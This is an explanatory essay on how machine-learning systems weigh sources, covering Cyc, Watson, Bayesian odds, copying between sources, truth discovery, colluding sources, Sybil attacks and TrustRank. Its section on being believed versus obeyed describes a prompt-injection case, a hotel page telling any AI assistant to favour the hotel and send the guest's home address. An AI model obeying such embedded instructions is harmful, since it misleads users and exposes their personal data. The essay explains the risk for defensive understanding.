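# Trusted sources in machine learning: how trust in training data is set and who sets it

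## What does it mean for a learning system to trust a source?

Machine-learning systems that answer questions get most of their knowledge from text written by people, such as encyclopedias, news reports, forum posts, scientific papers, and advertisements. Some of these sources are right more often than others, and many contradict each other. A system that learns from them gives some more weight than others, even if its builders never decided how much.

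A *source* is whoever or whatever a piece of data comes from, such as a website, an author, a dataset, a user or another model. Its *reliability* is how often its statements on a given kind of question are true. To *vet* a source is to examine and approve it before the system learns from it. *Provenance* is the record of where a piece of data came from and what people or programs did to it afterwards.

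Builders have vetted what goes into their systems to very different degrees. Cyc, a store of common-sense knowledge that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984, is near the most heavily vetted extreme. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe some 2,000 person-years of work, in which a small team wrote tens of millions of statements by hand in formal logic. Most are rules of thumb so obvious that nobody writes them down. For example, someone who reads that a horse entered a barn "while its head was still wet" knows that the wet head is the horse's, because horses have heads and barns do not. A Cyc editor records that knowledge, then looks for the most general version that still holds (animals have heads). Before a rule goes in, an editor checks that it is true by default and files it under the right context, since Jedi, for instance,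 exist in Star Wars but not in the real world. Cyc can then show the whole chain of reasoning behind an answer and where each rule in it came from.

Lenat was describing his own life's work there. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls the reception outside his company lukewarm, possibly because Cyc is a closed system. Even Cyc is less closed than it sounds. Its editors wrote the general rules, but it looks up most particular facts in databases or on the internet.

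Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, are near the other extreme. Their developers train them to predict text from huge collections of writing, much of it from web pages that nobody on the team has read. Lenat and Marcus complain that this training makes the output plausible but leaves its correctness to chance.

IBM's Watson, which beat two human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, was an intermediate case. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains that the team began with encyclopedias, dictionaries, newswire articles and literary works. A program then fetched web pages related to each document, cut them into short passages, and kept those that were most informative about the document's subject. This step tested passages for relevance, so false ones could still be kept. Source reliability became a factor later, when Watson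 was choosing an answer. More than fifty scoring components rated the evidence for each candidate answer, with source reliability as one of the criteria, and a learned formula combined the scores.

Around the time of the quiz victory Eric Brown, one of Watson's researchers, tried adding Urban Dictionary, a website of slang definitions. Lev-Ram (2013), in *Teaching IBM's Watson the meaning of 'OMG'*, reported what followed. Watson could not separate polite words from profane ones, and in testing it used the word "bullshit" in an answer to a researcher. Brown's team of 35 built a filter against swearing and deleted Urban Dictionary from the system. (The article also blames Wikipedia for some of Watson's bad habits, and it does not make clear which site the word came from.)

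Urban Dictionary is probably as good a guide as any to what "hot mess" means. It embarrassed IBM only when the site's vocabulary leaked into answers on other matters. A single rating for a whole source is therefore too coarse, because the same pages can be excellent evidence about slang and a terrible model of how to address a researcher. Nobody meant any harm in this case, whereas in 2016 users goaded Microsoft's chatbot Tay into abusive posts.

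### Trust as a change in the odds

*Trust* here means how much a statement from a source changes what the system believes or outputs. For a yes/no question, probability theory specifies how large that change should be.

Write the belief as odds, the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. Suppose a source answers such questions correctly with probability *r*, whichever answer is the true one. If the truth is yes, the source answers yes with probability *r*; if the truth is no, it answers yes by mistake, with probability 1 − *r*. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier odds by the ratio of the two:

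$$\text{odds after a yes} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{r}{1-r}$$

With *r* = 0.9 the multiplier is 9, so even odds become 9 to 1, or 90%. A claim that started at 1% rises only to about 8%, so a trustworthy source can report something surprising and still leave it improbable. With *r* = 0.5 the source is no better than chance, the multiplier is 1, and the report changes nothing. With *r* = 0.2 the multiplier is one quarter, and a yes should lower a probability of 50% to 20%. A source that is usually wrong is therefore still useful if one knows that it is usually wrong.

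The condition "whichever answer is the true one" matters because a source can have a high accuracy score and still be uninformative. A field guide that labels every mushroom edible is right 90% of the time in a wood where 90% of the mushrooms are edible, but its label carries no information, because a poisonous mushroom would get the same one. A source's informativeness depends on how much more often it answers yes when yes is true than when it is false.

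The threshold of one half applies only to yes/no questions. A source asked for a country's capital might name the right city 30% of the time and each of ten wrong cities 7% of the time. Its answer is usually wrong but still deserves some weight, because the source names the right city far more often than any particular wrong one.

If several sources make independent errors, their odds can be multiplied. This is the same as adding the logarithms of the odds, so trust in a source works somewhat like a number of votes. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) states the result for groups of people. If members judge independently and both answers are equally likely at the start, the group is right most often when each member's vote is weighted in proportion to log(*r*/(1 − *r*)), where *r* is the probability that the member is right.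 In the paper's example of a group of five, two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. Following one of the best members gives 90% accuracy, a simple majority vote gives 87.7%, and a weighted vote gives 92.7%. The weighted vote is the most accurate because the two better judges decide whenever they agree, and the other three decide only when those two disagree.

By this formula, one source with a reliability of 0.9 carries as much weight as about 5.4 sources with a reliability of 0.6. Each source's weight depends only on its own reliability, not on the other sources in the group. This property is useful for anyone who wants to vet sources one at a time and give each a permanent weight, but it no longer holds once the sources influence each other.

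### When sources copy one another

If two independent sources, each right with probability 0.9, both answer yes, even odds become 81 to 1, or nearly 99%. If the second source copied the first, it would repeat the first's yes whether or not yes was true, so its answer adds no evidence and the odds stay at 9 to 1. A reader who mistakes the copy for an independent source overstates the odds by a factor of nine, and each further copy counted this way multiplies the error by nine again.

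In practice, copying is usually partial. If the second source copies half its answers and produces the other half independently, its agreement raises the odds from 9 to 1 to about 15.5 to 1, well below the 81 to 1 that a fully independent source would give.

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) shows how copying can make a plain majority vote wrong. In its example, five websites list the employers of five computer scientists. The first site has all five right, and the third has three wrong. The fourth copied the third's list exactly, and the fifth copied it with one further error. These three sites outvote the other two, so the majority is wrong about three of the five people. Counting the copied list once would remove that majority.

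Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared right answers, because a question has one right answer but many wrong ones. Two careful, independent sources will often agree on the truth but will seldom make the same error. In an illustrative example using the formulas of Dong and colleagues, two sources each err 20% of the time on questions with ten equally likely wrong answers. If the sources are independent, they give the same wrong answer to 0.4% of questions. If one copies 80% of its entries from the other, the figure is about 16%, forty times as high. Agreement on right answers rises only from 64% to 77%.

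A copied claim can still add evidence, though. The philosopher Alvin Goldman warned novices against just counting the experts on each side of a disagreement. *When experts disagree* (2006) accepts that counting is often a bad idea but rejects the general principle about non-independent opinions behind his warning. The odds formula shows how such a principle can fail. Suppose an editor reposts nine in ten of the true claims she sees but only six in ten of the false ones. Her repost multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1.5, even though she originated nothing, because she filters out a larger share of the false claims. A second source's repetition adds evidence if the source would have been less likely to repeat the claim had it been false.

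Dependence between sources can even make their agreement a sign that they are wrong. Shapley and Grofman imagine three judges, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. If all three agree, they have all given that judge's wrong answer.

### Where developers set trust in a language model

None of this arithmetic appears explicitly in the usual training of a language model. Training has two main stages, and many finished systems also take in text in a third way.

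*Pretraining* is the first and by far the largest stage. A program works through a very large collection of text. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word), and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable. Nothing in this process checks whether the text is true. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a much smaller, chosen set, such as example answers that people have written or rated, and does much to shape how the system behaves towards users. *Retrieval* happens after training. When a user asks a question, a search program finds relevant documents and adds their text to the question for the model to use, without changing the model's internal numbers.

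A bad source is easier to remove from a retrieval index than from a trained model. A developer can delete a document from the index in minutes, much as Brown's team deleted Urban Dictionary. But a pretraining document's influence is spread through the model's parameters, and the sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without that document.

Suppose that nine pages in a pretraining collection date the opening of a bridge to 1912 and one page dates it to 1921. If nothing in the surrounding text tells the pages apart, a model that has learned only to predict the collection well will put about 90% on 1912, however reliable or independent the pages are. The odds formula takes both into account. If all ten pages are independent and have *r* = 0.6, it favours 1912 by about 26 to 1. If the nine all copied one page that is no more reliable than the tenth, the odds are even. If the nine are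 independent with *r* = 0.6 but the lone page is the engineer's own record, with *r* = 0.99, the formula favours 1921 by about 2.6 to 1.

What moves that figure is a handful of decisions by developers:

- Which sources to collect. A page that the developers never download has no influence on training. If a newspaper blocks their download program, the model learns nothing from it directly, however accurate it is.
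- What to filter out. Developers discard a good part of what they collect, often with quality filters, which are rules or trained classifiers that keep or drop documents.
- How often to repeat each source. Three passes through an encyclopedia for every one through a forum give each encyclopedia sentence roughly three times the pull. Deleting duplicate pages works in the other direction, as a crude correction for copying.
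- Whether to show the model where a text came from. With a web address at the top, a medical journal and a supplement shop are at least distinguishable. Without one, the model has only their style and content to go on.
- What the system may look up later, and in what order the search program ranks the results.

Hardly any of these choices look like decisions about trust to the people making them. A developer repeats the encyclopedia in the training data because test scores went up, or drops a page because it is very short or full of swear words. Watson had a component that explicitly accounted for source reliability, and anyone can read the weights in a weighted vote. An ordinary language model has no explicit measure of source reliability to inspect. To find out how far it trusts a given newspaper, someone has to change what the newspaper reports, hold everything else fixed, and measure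 how much the output changes.

### Being believed and being obeyed

The odds formula applies to statements, which are true or false, but not to the instructions that documents also contain. A hotel's web page might give the correct check-in time and also include an instruction for any AI assistant to recommend this hotel above all others and send the guest's home address to the manager. The page is excellent evidence about the check-in time, perhaps with *r* = 0.99. The instruction can't be assigned a probability of being correct, because it is a request. Whoever wrote it has no standing to make that request, however accurate the rest of the page is.

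A person's authority to direct an assistant comes from their role. A user may direct the assistant within limits that its developer sets, even when the user is mistaken about the facts. If a user asks for a trip planned for the public holiday on Monday, the assistant can follow the request and still point out that the holiday is on Tuesday. Authority therefore doesn't depend on reliability, and a reference work can be highly reliable without having any authority over the assistant.

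The design of older systems kept the two apart. Watson searched its passages for candidate answers and evidence, and nothing in the design that Ferrucci and colleagues describe carries out a command found in a passage. A language model receives the user's request and the retrieved web page as one run of text, and its ability to follow instructions in the request works equally well on instructions in the page. Checking the page for accuracy does not prevent this, since a page can pass every factual check and still contain the instruction about the home address.

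## Can a learner tell which sources are reliable from the data alone?

The odds formula requires a reliability *r* for every source but doesn't show how to find it. If someone already knows the right answers to a sample of questions, they can estimate *r* by counting how many each source got right. Often nobody knows the answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem in patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true answer may not be recorded. According to Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, Dawid and Skene's data came from five anaesthetists who had rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. Dawid and Skene used only such ratings to estimate how often each observer was wrong.

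Computer scientists call the general task *truth discovery*. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, describe a loop that most of its methods share:

1. Give every source the same weight.
2. For each question, accept the answer with the most weight behind it.
3. Score each source by how often it gave the accepted answers, and set its new weight from that score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

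In the survey's example, three sources give the birthplaces of six politicians. Two give Kenya for Barack Obama and one gives Hawaii, so a majority vote produces the wrong answer. There is also a majority answer for four of the other politicians, but all three sources differ on Gandhi. Across the five politicians with a majority answer, the Hawaii source agrees with the majority four times, one Kenya source also agrees four times, and the other agrees twice. If each question is treated as a choice between two answers, Shapley and Grofman's log-odds formula gives the sources weights of 1.39, 1.39 and −0.41, in that order. Hawaii now beats Kenya by 1.39 to 0.98. In the next round the Hawaii source has a perfect score, so its answer for Gandhi is chosen too.

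The loop can also estimate how many cases the sources missed. Walter and Irwig report on three radiologists who examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. At least two of the three saw it in 76 men, or 4.5%. The fitted model estimates that 5.4% of the men had it and that individual readers missed between 24% and 36% of those affected. This method needs at least three readers. The model has seven unknowns (the share of affected men, and two error rates for each reader), and the eight possible patterns of yes/no readings give seven independent counts. Two readers would give only three independent counts for five unknowns.

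The second reader had the lowest estimated accuracy. Walter and Irwig add that the figures are also consistent with the other two readers having tended to make the same mistakes.

### The mirror image

Take any proposed set of true answers to a list of yes/no questions. For source *i*, let *a* be the number of its answers that match the proposal and *b* the number that do not. If the sources err independently, and source *i* is right with probability *p*, then the probability of everything the sources said (the *likelihood* of the proposal) is

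$$L = \prod_i p_i^{\,a_i}\,(1-p_i)^{\,b_i}$$

If we reverse every proposed answer, each match becomes a mismatch, so *a* and *b* trade places. If we also replace every *p* by 1 − *p*, the product stays the same, so no number of answers can favour one version over the other.

The X-ray readings have a mirror image of this kind, in which 94.6% of the men have thickened membranes, each radiologist misses at least 96% of those cases, and each reports thickening in about two thirds to three quarters of the healthy men. It fits the 1,692 records as well as the sensible account does. Nobody would believe it, because radiologists are trained and have been tested against better evidence, but that knowledge comes from outside the table of readings.

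Statisticians therefore add an assumption. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation*, list three commonly used with Dawid and Skene's model: every source is right at least half the time, the sources are right at least half the time on average, or one particular source is right at least half the time. The guarantee in *Snorkel* (2017), a system that combines rough labelling rules into training labels for other programs, also requires an average accuracy above one half, as well as independent errors. With fifty rules that apply to every item and are right 70% of the time on average, its formula caps the error of the combined labels at about 1.8%, but at an average of 50% the cap rises to 100%.

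Li and colleagues point out that most methods start by giving every source equal weight, so their results may depend on the majority of sources being reliable.

### Two honest sources and three colluders

Suppose two honest sources answer ten yes/no questions correctly, while three others have agreed to give the same list of eight wrong answers and two right ones. Their wrong answers are an example of a *coherent error*, a set of false statements that agree with each other because they follow one consistent rule.

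The first vote goes 3 to 2 for the colluders on the eight disputed questions, so the learner gets eight of the ten wrong. It then scores the sources against those answers, giving the colluders 10 out of 10 and the honest pair 2 out of 10. In the next round the colluders have more weight, so the answers stay the same and the loop stops.

Comparing likelihoods instead of running the loop would do no better. A source that matches the proposed answers on two questions out of ten has a likelihood of at most 0.2² × 0.8⁸, or about 0.0067. Three sources match the true answers this poorly, but only two match the colluders' answers this poorly. If the errors are independent, the colluders' account is therefore 1/0.0067, or about 149, times more likely. With a hundred questions in the same proportions, the factor would be 149 to the tenth power, so more data of this sort makes the learner more confident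 in the wrong answers.

Counting mirror images, four accounts are in play:

| Account | Honest pair's accuracy | Colluders' accuracy | Relative likelihood | Questions the learner gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pair always right (the truth) | 100% | 20% | 1 | 10 |
| Honest pair always wrong | 0% | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| Colluders always right | 20% | 100% | 149 | 2 |
| Colluders always wrong | 80% | 0% | 149 | 8 |

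The standard assumptions do not lead the learner to the truth in this example. Assuming that average accuracy is above one half is correct (the true average is 52%), but it also allows "colluders always right", which then wins by 149 to 1. Assuming that most sources beat chance is worse, because it is false and so rules out the truth. If the learner knows only that a particular honest source beats chance, the model selects "colluders always wrong", which gets eight questions right but reverses the two answers on which all five sources agreed.

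### Discounting the bloc

The factor of 149 comes from counting one list three times. If the learner knows that the three sources belong to one owner and counts them once, the honest account has one badly matching source to explain and the colluders' account still has two, so the odds become 149 to 1 in favour of the truth. (In a *Sybil attack*, where one party poses as many independent sources, the attacker hides exactly this information.)

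Without ownership records, the learner has to infer copying from the answers, and here the honest pair look as suspicious as the colluders because they also agree on all ten questions. Counting each group as a single source leaves two conflicting lists that are equally likely to be right. Dong and colleagues' test of shared mistakes doesn't help, since it depends on knowing which answers are mistakes. A learner that has already accepted the colluders' answers would wrongly count eight shared mistakes for the honest pair.

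*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) tested these ideas on thirteen question-answering programs built on five language models. Six ran on one weak model, Llama 3.2, and were right on 43–49% of 160 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. Four ran on a stronger model, Qwen 2.5, and were right on 76–83%. A majority vote scored 62.4%. Dawid and Skene's method scored 50.0%, because it gave the same answer as most of the Llama programs on nearly every question. Giving less weight to programs that shared a base model raised the score to 71.6%. Dawid and Skene's method beat the majority vote on simulated sources with independent errors, so its low score on the real programs came from their shared errors.

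Discounting can also reduce accuracy. When Berti-Equille drew random smaller groups of programs in which the largest family was also the most accurate, discounting that family did worse than a plain vote in 84% of cases on MMLU. Choosing between the two methods therefore requires knowing whether the largest family is accurate. Berti-Equille tried two statistics that might reveal this without known answers, but neither did noticeably better than chance over all four benchmarks combined. The programs all used fairly small models, and larger ones may share fewer errors.

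Some blocs can be detected from the data alone. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) describes an experiment in which several sources kept agreeing with each other by repeating generic statements. Majority scoring rated them the most reliable, while a form of *peer prediction* rated them very low. In general, such methods credit sources only for agreeing on a particular question more than their habits would lead them to agree on any question, so a source that always says the same thing gets no credit. The three colluders would still pass, because their false answers change from question to question just as true ones do.

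### Checking a few answers

Suppose someone picks one of the ten questions in the five-source example at random and checks its answer independently of the sources. The colluders got eight of the ten wrong, so the check exposes them with probability 0.8. Two random checks miss them only if they fall on the two questions the colluders got right, which is one pair out of 45, so two checks expose them with probability 44/45, or about 98%. Three checks always expose them. If the checker compares the sources' answers first, one check is enough, because the sources disagree on exactly eight questions and checking any of those shows which side is wrong.

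Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, use disagreement in this way to learn from a crowd in which most workers may be hostile. In a simple case, one fifth of the workers are honest and always right, and the rest may do anything. If more than 80% of the crowd agree on an answer, at least one honest worker is among them, so the answer is right and needs no check. If 80% or fewer agree, the learner asks a trusted expert and removes every worker who got the question wrong. Each check removes at least a fifth of the remaining workers, so the honest workers are in the majority after at most five checks.

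Zeng and Shen's result also holds when honest workers make some mistakes, but if honest workers are a fifth of the crowd, their error rate has to stay below 1.25%.

A wrong majority does not require hostility. Zeng and Shen cite a survey in which more than 60% of respondents confidently agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.)

### When half or more of the data could be anything

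The five-source example is a small case of a general result. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) consider a dataset in which a fraction α of the points are genuine samples of what the learner wants to measure. They assume nothing about the rest, which an adversary may have chosen after studying the genuine points.

If half or less of the data is reliable, no method can guarantee a single accurate answer. For example, half the heights in a dataset might be real measurements centred on 170 cm, and the other half invented with the same spread but centred on 190 cm. The dataset would be the same if the 190 cm half were real and the 170 cm half invented. A rule that gives one answer would therefore give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

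A learner may still be able to produce a short list of answers. An algorithm for *list-decodable learning* returns several candidates and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth. False points that resemble the honest ones can shift an estimate only slightly, while those that would shift it a long way form a separate cluster that the algorithm can detect. If a fraction α of the data is honest, each candidate must be supported by roughly that fraction of the data, so the list needs only about 1/α candidates that are far apart, or about four when a quarter of the data is honest.

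Choosing among the candidates takes outside information. In what Charikar and colleagues call the *semi-verified* model, the learner also has a few points that someone has checked, and they argue informally that about log(*m*) of these are enough for *m* candidates. If each bad candidate fails on a random checked point at least half the time, each point removes, on average, at least half of the remaining bad candidates. Twenty points would leave an expected 0.001 bad candidates or fewer from a list of a thousand, and a list of a million would need only ten more points for the same result.

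The checked points have to be a representative sample of what the learner wants to know. If a checker looks up only famous facts because they are easy to find, a bloc of sources that lies only about obscure facts will pass.

*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) shows that a learner can succeed with a very small share of honest reviewers if some items have been checked. Each reviewer judges *r* items as true or false, so there are 2^*r* possible patterns of judgement. Suppose honest reviewers make no errors and are more than 1/2^*r* of the total. Then for any *r* items, the true pattern turns up more often than average, so some other pattern must turn up less often than average, and the learner can rule that one out. After doing this for every group of *r* items, the learner needs only a fixed number of checked items, however many items there are in all, to recover nearly all the true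 values. With ten judgements per reviewer, an honest share of just over 1 in 1,024 is enough.

The number of reviewers also has to grow at least as fast as the number of items to the power *r*, where *r* is the number of judgements per reviewer. The "fixed" number of checks in Meister and Valiant's fast algorithm grows as 4^*r*, which is about a million for ten judgements per reviewer, before any other factors. A slower method needs far fewer checks.

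More recent work improves the accuracy of the candidates. For bell-shaped data with the same known spread in every direction, earlier algorithms returned lists whose best entry could still be off by more than a standard deviation. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, prove that a longer list can contain an entry within any chosen distance ε of the true average. The necessary length is

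$$L = \exp\left(O\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\right)$$

and no method can do with a substantially shorter list. It takes on the order of log(*L*)/ε² trusted points to pick a good entry, however many quantities each data point records. Trusted points alone would have to increase in number with those quantities, so a large untrusted dataset can save a great deal of checking.

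For now, the saving is theoretical. If a quarter of the data is honest, ε is a tenth of a standard deviation and the unstated constant is one, the list has around 10⁸³ entries, and the theorem requires a number of untrusted data points exponential in the length of the list.

### When only a few examples are malicious

An honest majority does not solve the problem either. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Michael Kearns and Ming Li studied learning a rule from examples when an adversary controls some fraction of them. They proved that a learner can guarantee an error rate of at most ε only if that fraction is less than ε/(1 + ε), even with unlimited computing power.

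The argument requires only two rival rules that disagree on one kind of case, which makes up 10% of all cases. Suppose a learner gets 100 honest examples, about ten of which are disputed cases, and an adversary adds ten more disputed cases with the opposite labels. The learner now sees about ten examples supporting each rule, and would see the same if the other rule were true. Whichever rule it picks, it could be wrong on 10% of cases, even though 91% of its examples were honest.

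The learner therefore needs an honest majority on each subject. The adversary in this proof ignores the well-covered 90% and puts all its examples into a topic where ten are enough to match the number of honest ones.

### Coherence and testimony

Philosophers have argued over a version of this problem for centuries, and coherence theorists hold that agreement among sources can be enough, without checked answers. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), C. I. Lewis argued that when individually unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make it highly probable.

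The earlier example of a country's capital supports him. In that example, a source names the right city 30% of the time and each of ten wrong cities 7% of the time. If all eleven cities are equally likely at the start and two such independent sources name the same one, the chance that they are right is about 65%. If three sources agree, the chance is about 89%.

Lewis's argument doesn't need a trusted core, but it assumes that the sources are independent and that each is more likely to name the true city than any particular false one. If the second and third sources copied the first, the chance that they are right stays at 30%. If the sources name cities at random, three that agree are right one time in eleven, the same as one alone. This counts against Laurence BonJour's view, in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), that agreement can create credibility even where no single report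 has any.

A learner that is unsure whether its sources are experts or random guessers can learn something from their agreement, because experts agree more often than guessers do. Colluders also agree more often, so the learner can take agreement as a sign of expertise only if it already thought collusion unlikely.

David Hume and Thomas Reid disagreed about where trust in testimony comes from. In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume held that we believe witnesses because experience has shown us that their reports usually match the facts. Reid replied in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that people are born with a tendency to tell the truth and another to believe what they hear. He argued that if trust came from experience, small children would have the least of it, but they have the most.

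In Hume's account, a person's direct observations form a trusted core. C. A. J. Coady objected in *Testimony* (1992) that nobody has observed nearly enough to justify the trust they place in others, because most of the facts people use to check a report also came from someone else's report. A learner that has only text is in a harder position than Hume's observer because it can compare reports only with other reports.

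Reid in effect assumes that each source is more accurate than chance until evidence counts against it. This works for a child in a mostly truthful household. But in the five-source example, the evidence against the two honest sources comes from the three colluders, so a learner that started by trusting everyone equally would end up distrusting the honest pair.

### What this leaves open about ordinary data

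The theorems of Charikar and colleagues and of Kearns and Li concern the worst case, where bad data is arranged so that no method can guarantee the right answer. They don't show that errors in encyclopedias, newspapers and forums are arranged this way, and many ordinary errors aren't. People misremember dates in different directions and mistype different digits, so the answer that unconnected sources share is often the true one. In Berti-Equille's simulation of thirteen independent sources, some of them right only 30% of the time, Dawid and Skene's method answered 99.2% of questions correctly and a majority vote 97.8%.

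The theorems also don't establish how common the bad arrangements are. Li and colleagues mention a project to extract facts from text in which 62% of the correct responses came from only one or two of the eighteen systems, so a vote would have had trouble there even without an adversary.

A few checked answers can help more than a better voting scheme, depending on how the learner uses them. When Berti-Equille fixed the correct answers to up to a fifth of the questions and ran the reweighting loop as before, accuracy on the remaining questions changed by at most two percentage points. Using twenty checked questions to choose the best program, and then relying on that program alone, gave 80.5% accuracy on MMLU, compared with 71.1% for the discounted vote. This approach beat every method of combining answers on three of the four benchmarks. On the fourth, a set of school science questions,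 nearly all the programs already answered correctly.

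## How can trust spread from a few checked sources to many others?

Berti-Equille could rate thirteen programs with twenty checked questions because every program had answered them. The web has millions of sites, too many for people to inspect, and most contain no answers to any given set of twenty questions. Search companies and researchers have therefore looked for ways to use a *trusted core*, a small set of sources or data that people have checked, to estimate how far to trust the rest. These methods have to work even though people can create new sources whenever they like.

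### When identities are free

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur studied this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where computers store files or do calculations for one another without a central server. Such a network can protect itself by giving the same job to several computers and comparing the results, but this fails if one attacker controls them all. Douceur asked whether a participant could tell real identities from forged ones without an authority to certify them.

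The participant could set a test that one computer cannot pass twice at the same time. For example, it could send each identity a different puzzle that takes many random guesses to solve but only one step to check. Douceur proved four limits on this approach:

- An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants.
- If the tests take place at different times, one attacker can pass as any number of participants by using the same computer again.
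- If a participant accepts any newcomer that *q* accepted identities vouch for, then *q* attackers, or fewer with enough computing power to pose as *q*, can bring in unlimited fakes.
- If honest participants do not coordinate when they run their tests, even an attacker with the weakest computer can present about one identity for every *q* honest participants.

Without an authority, participants can therefore tell identities apart only if they all have nearly equal resources, they all test every identity at the same moment, and a newcomer needs more participants to vouch for it than there are attackers in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large network. They are also unrealistic for websites, whose owners have very unequal budgets and can open a new site on any day.

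Some systems rely on an authority implicitly. Douceur mentions a storage network that identifies computers partly by their internet addresses, and so depends on whoever allocates the addresses. Someone who counts each web domain as a separate source likewise depends on the companies that register domains, which will sell one customer as many as they want.

### Why the starting point matters

A reputation rule scores each participant using a record of who trusts whom, and how much. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that a large class of these rules cannot withstand fake identities. Loiseau (2016) gives the conditions in *Network Economics*, a set of lectures. A rule is *symmetric* if its scores depend only on the pattern of links, so that swapping two participants' names swaps their scores and changes nothing else. An attacker may split into several identities,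 divide among them the trust that others had placed in the attacker without increasing the total, and choose all the links from those identities. A rule is *rank-sybilproof* if no such attack lets any of the attacker's identities catch up with someone who ranked above the attacker before the attack.

The theorem is that no symmetric rule is rank-sybilproof, except useless rules that give everyone the same score. Suppose an attacker ranks below a participant called W. The attacker uses fake identities to create a complete copy of the network, including W and all the links. The two networks have the same structure, so a symmetric rule gives both Ws the same score, and the attacker now owns an identity that ranks level with W. Loiseau adds that the theorem holds even if the attacker can create only one extra identity.

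The theorem need not hold for rules that start from a chosen participant, because a duplicate network has no link from that participant. PathRank, for example, ranks participants by the length of the shortest chain of trust from the starting point, counting strong trust as a short step. An attacker can't lengthen the chain of anyone ranked above it, because that chain is shorter than the attacker's own and so can't pass through the attacker. The attacker's fake participants can't get closer to the start than the attacker's own incoming links allow.

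However, an asymmetric rule is not always safe. The *maximum flow* rule treats each link as a pipe of limited width and scores participants by how much trust can flow to them from the start. Suppose the start trusts V with 3 units and W with 2, and V trusts W with 2. W scores 4 and V scores 3. If V withdraws its trust from W, W's score drops to 2, below V's. V cannot raise its own score under this rule, a property Loiseau calls *value-sybilproof*, but it can improve its rank by lowering W's score.

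Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that even if no fake scores higher than its owner, the fakes' combined score can be enormous. If V creates a hundred fakes and trusts each with 3 units, each of them scores 3, because the rule measures the flow to one participant at a time. Weighting votes by these scores then gives V's side 303 votes instead of 3. SumUp, a voting system that Tran, Min and colleagues (2009) describe in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, aims to prevent this by limiting the combined flow of all votes to a chosen vote collector. It is meant to ensure that an attacker can cast no more bogus votes than there are links from honest users to the attacker's identities.

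### TrustRank and the links between websites

Google's original ranking method, PageRank, treated a link from one web page to another as an endorsement, and gave more weight to endorsements from pages that had many themselves. It treats all pages alike, so the theorem applies to it. Spammers, who build pages to mislead search engines, exploited it by creating large groups of pages that linked to one another. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, changed the starting point:

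1. Choose a limited number of pages from which links lead to many others.
2. Have a person inspect them and keep the good ones.
3. Divide a starting score of 1 equally among the good ones, and give every other page 0. Call this list of starting scores *d*.
4. Let each page pass most of its score along its links, in equal shares, then top up the checked pages from *d*. Repeat until the scores settle.

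In symbols, the final scores *t* satisfy

$$t = b\,T\,t + (1-b)\,d$$

where *T* divides each page's score among the pages it links to, and *b* is the fraction passed on, usually 0.85. Trust shrinks with every step away from the checked pages, because a friend of a friend is a less certain bet. It also shrinks when a page has many links, because people who link to hundreds of pages probably chose each one less carefully. PageRank uses the same formula but spreads *d* equally over all pages.

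In a web of five pages, a person has checked page A, which links to B, and B links to C. Two spam pages, S1 and S2, link only to each other. (The example ignores the score lost at C, which has no outgoing links.) Under PageRank every page receives 0.15/5 = 0.03 from *d*, and this is A's whole score because no page links to it. Each spam page also receives 85% of the other's score, so its score is *x* = 0.03 + 0.85*x*, which gives 0.20. Under TrustRank only A receives anything from *d*, so both spam pages score zero.

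If B's owner is tricked into linking to S1 as well, perhaps by a spammer's comment on a message board, B sends C and S1 equal shares of 0.054. C's score is then 0.054, but S1 passes score to S2 and gets 72% of its own score back, which raises S1's score to 3.6 times its share from B.

| Page | PageRank | TrustRank | TrustRank after B links to S1 | Chance of a visit before a restart, after B links to S1 |
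|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (checked) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.056 | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.077 | 0.108 | 0.054 | 0.36 |
| S1 (spam) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.195 | 0.36 |
| S2 (spam) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.166 | 0.31 |

One bad link has put both spam pages above the only page that anyone checked.

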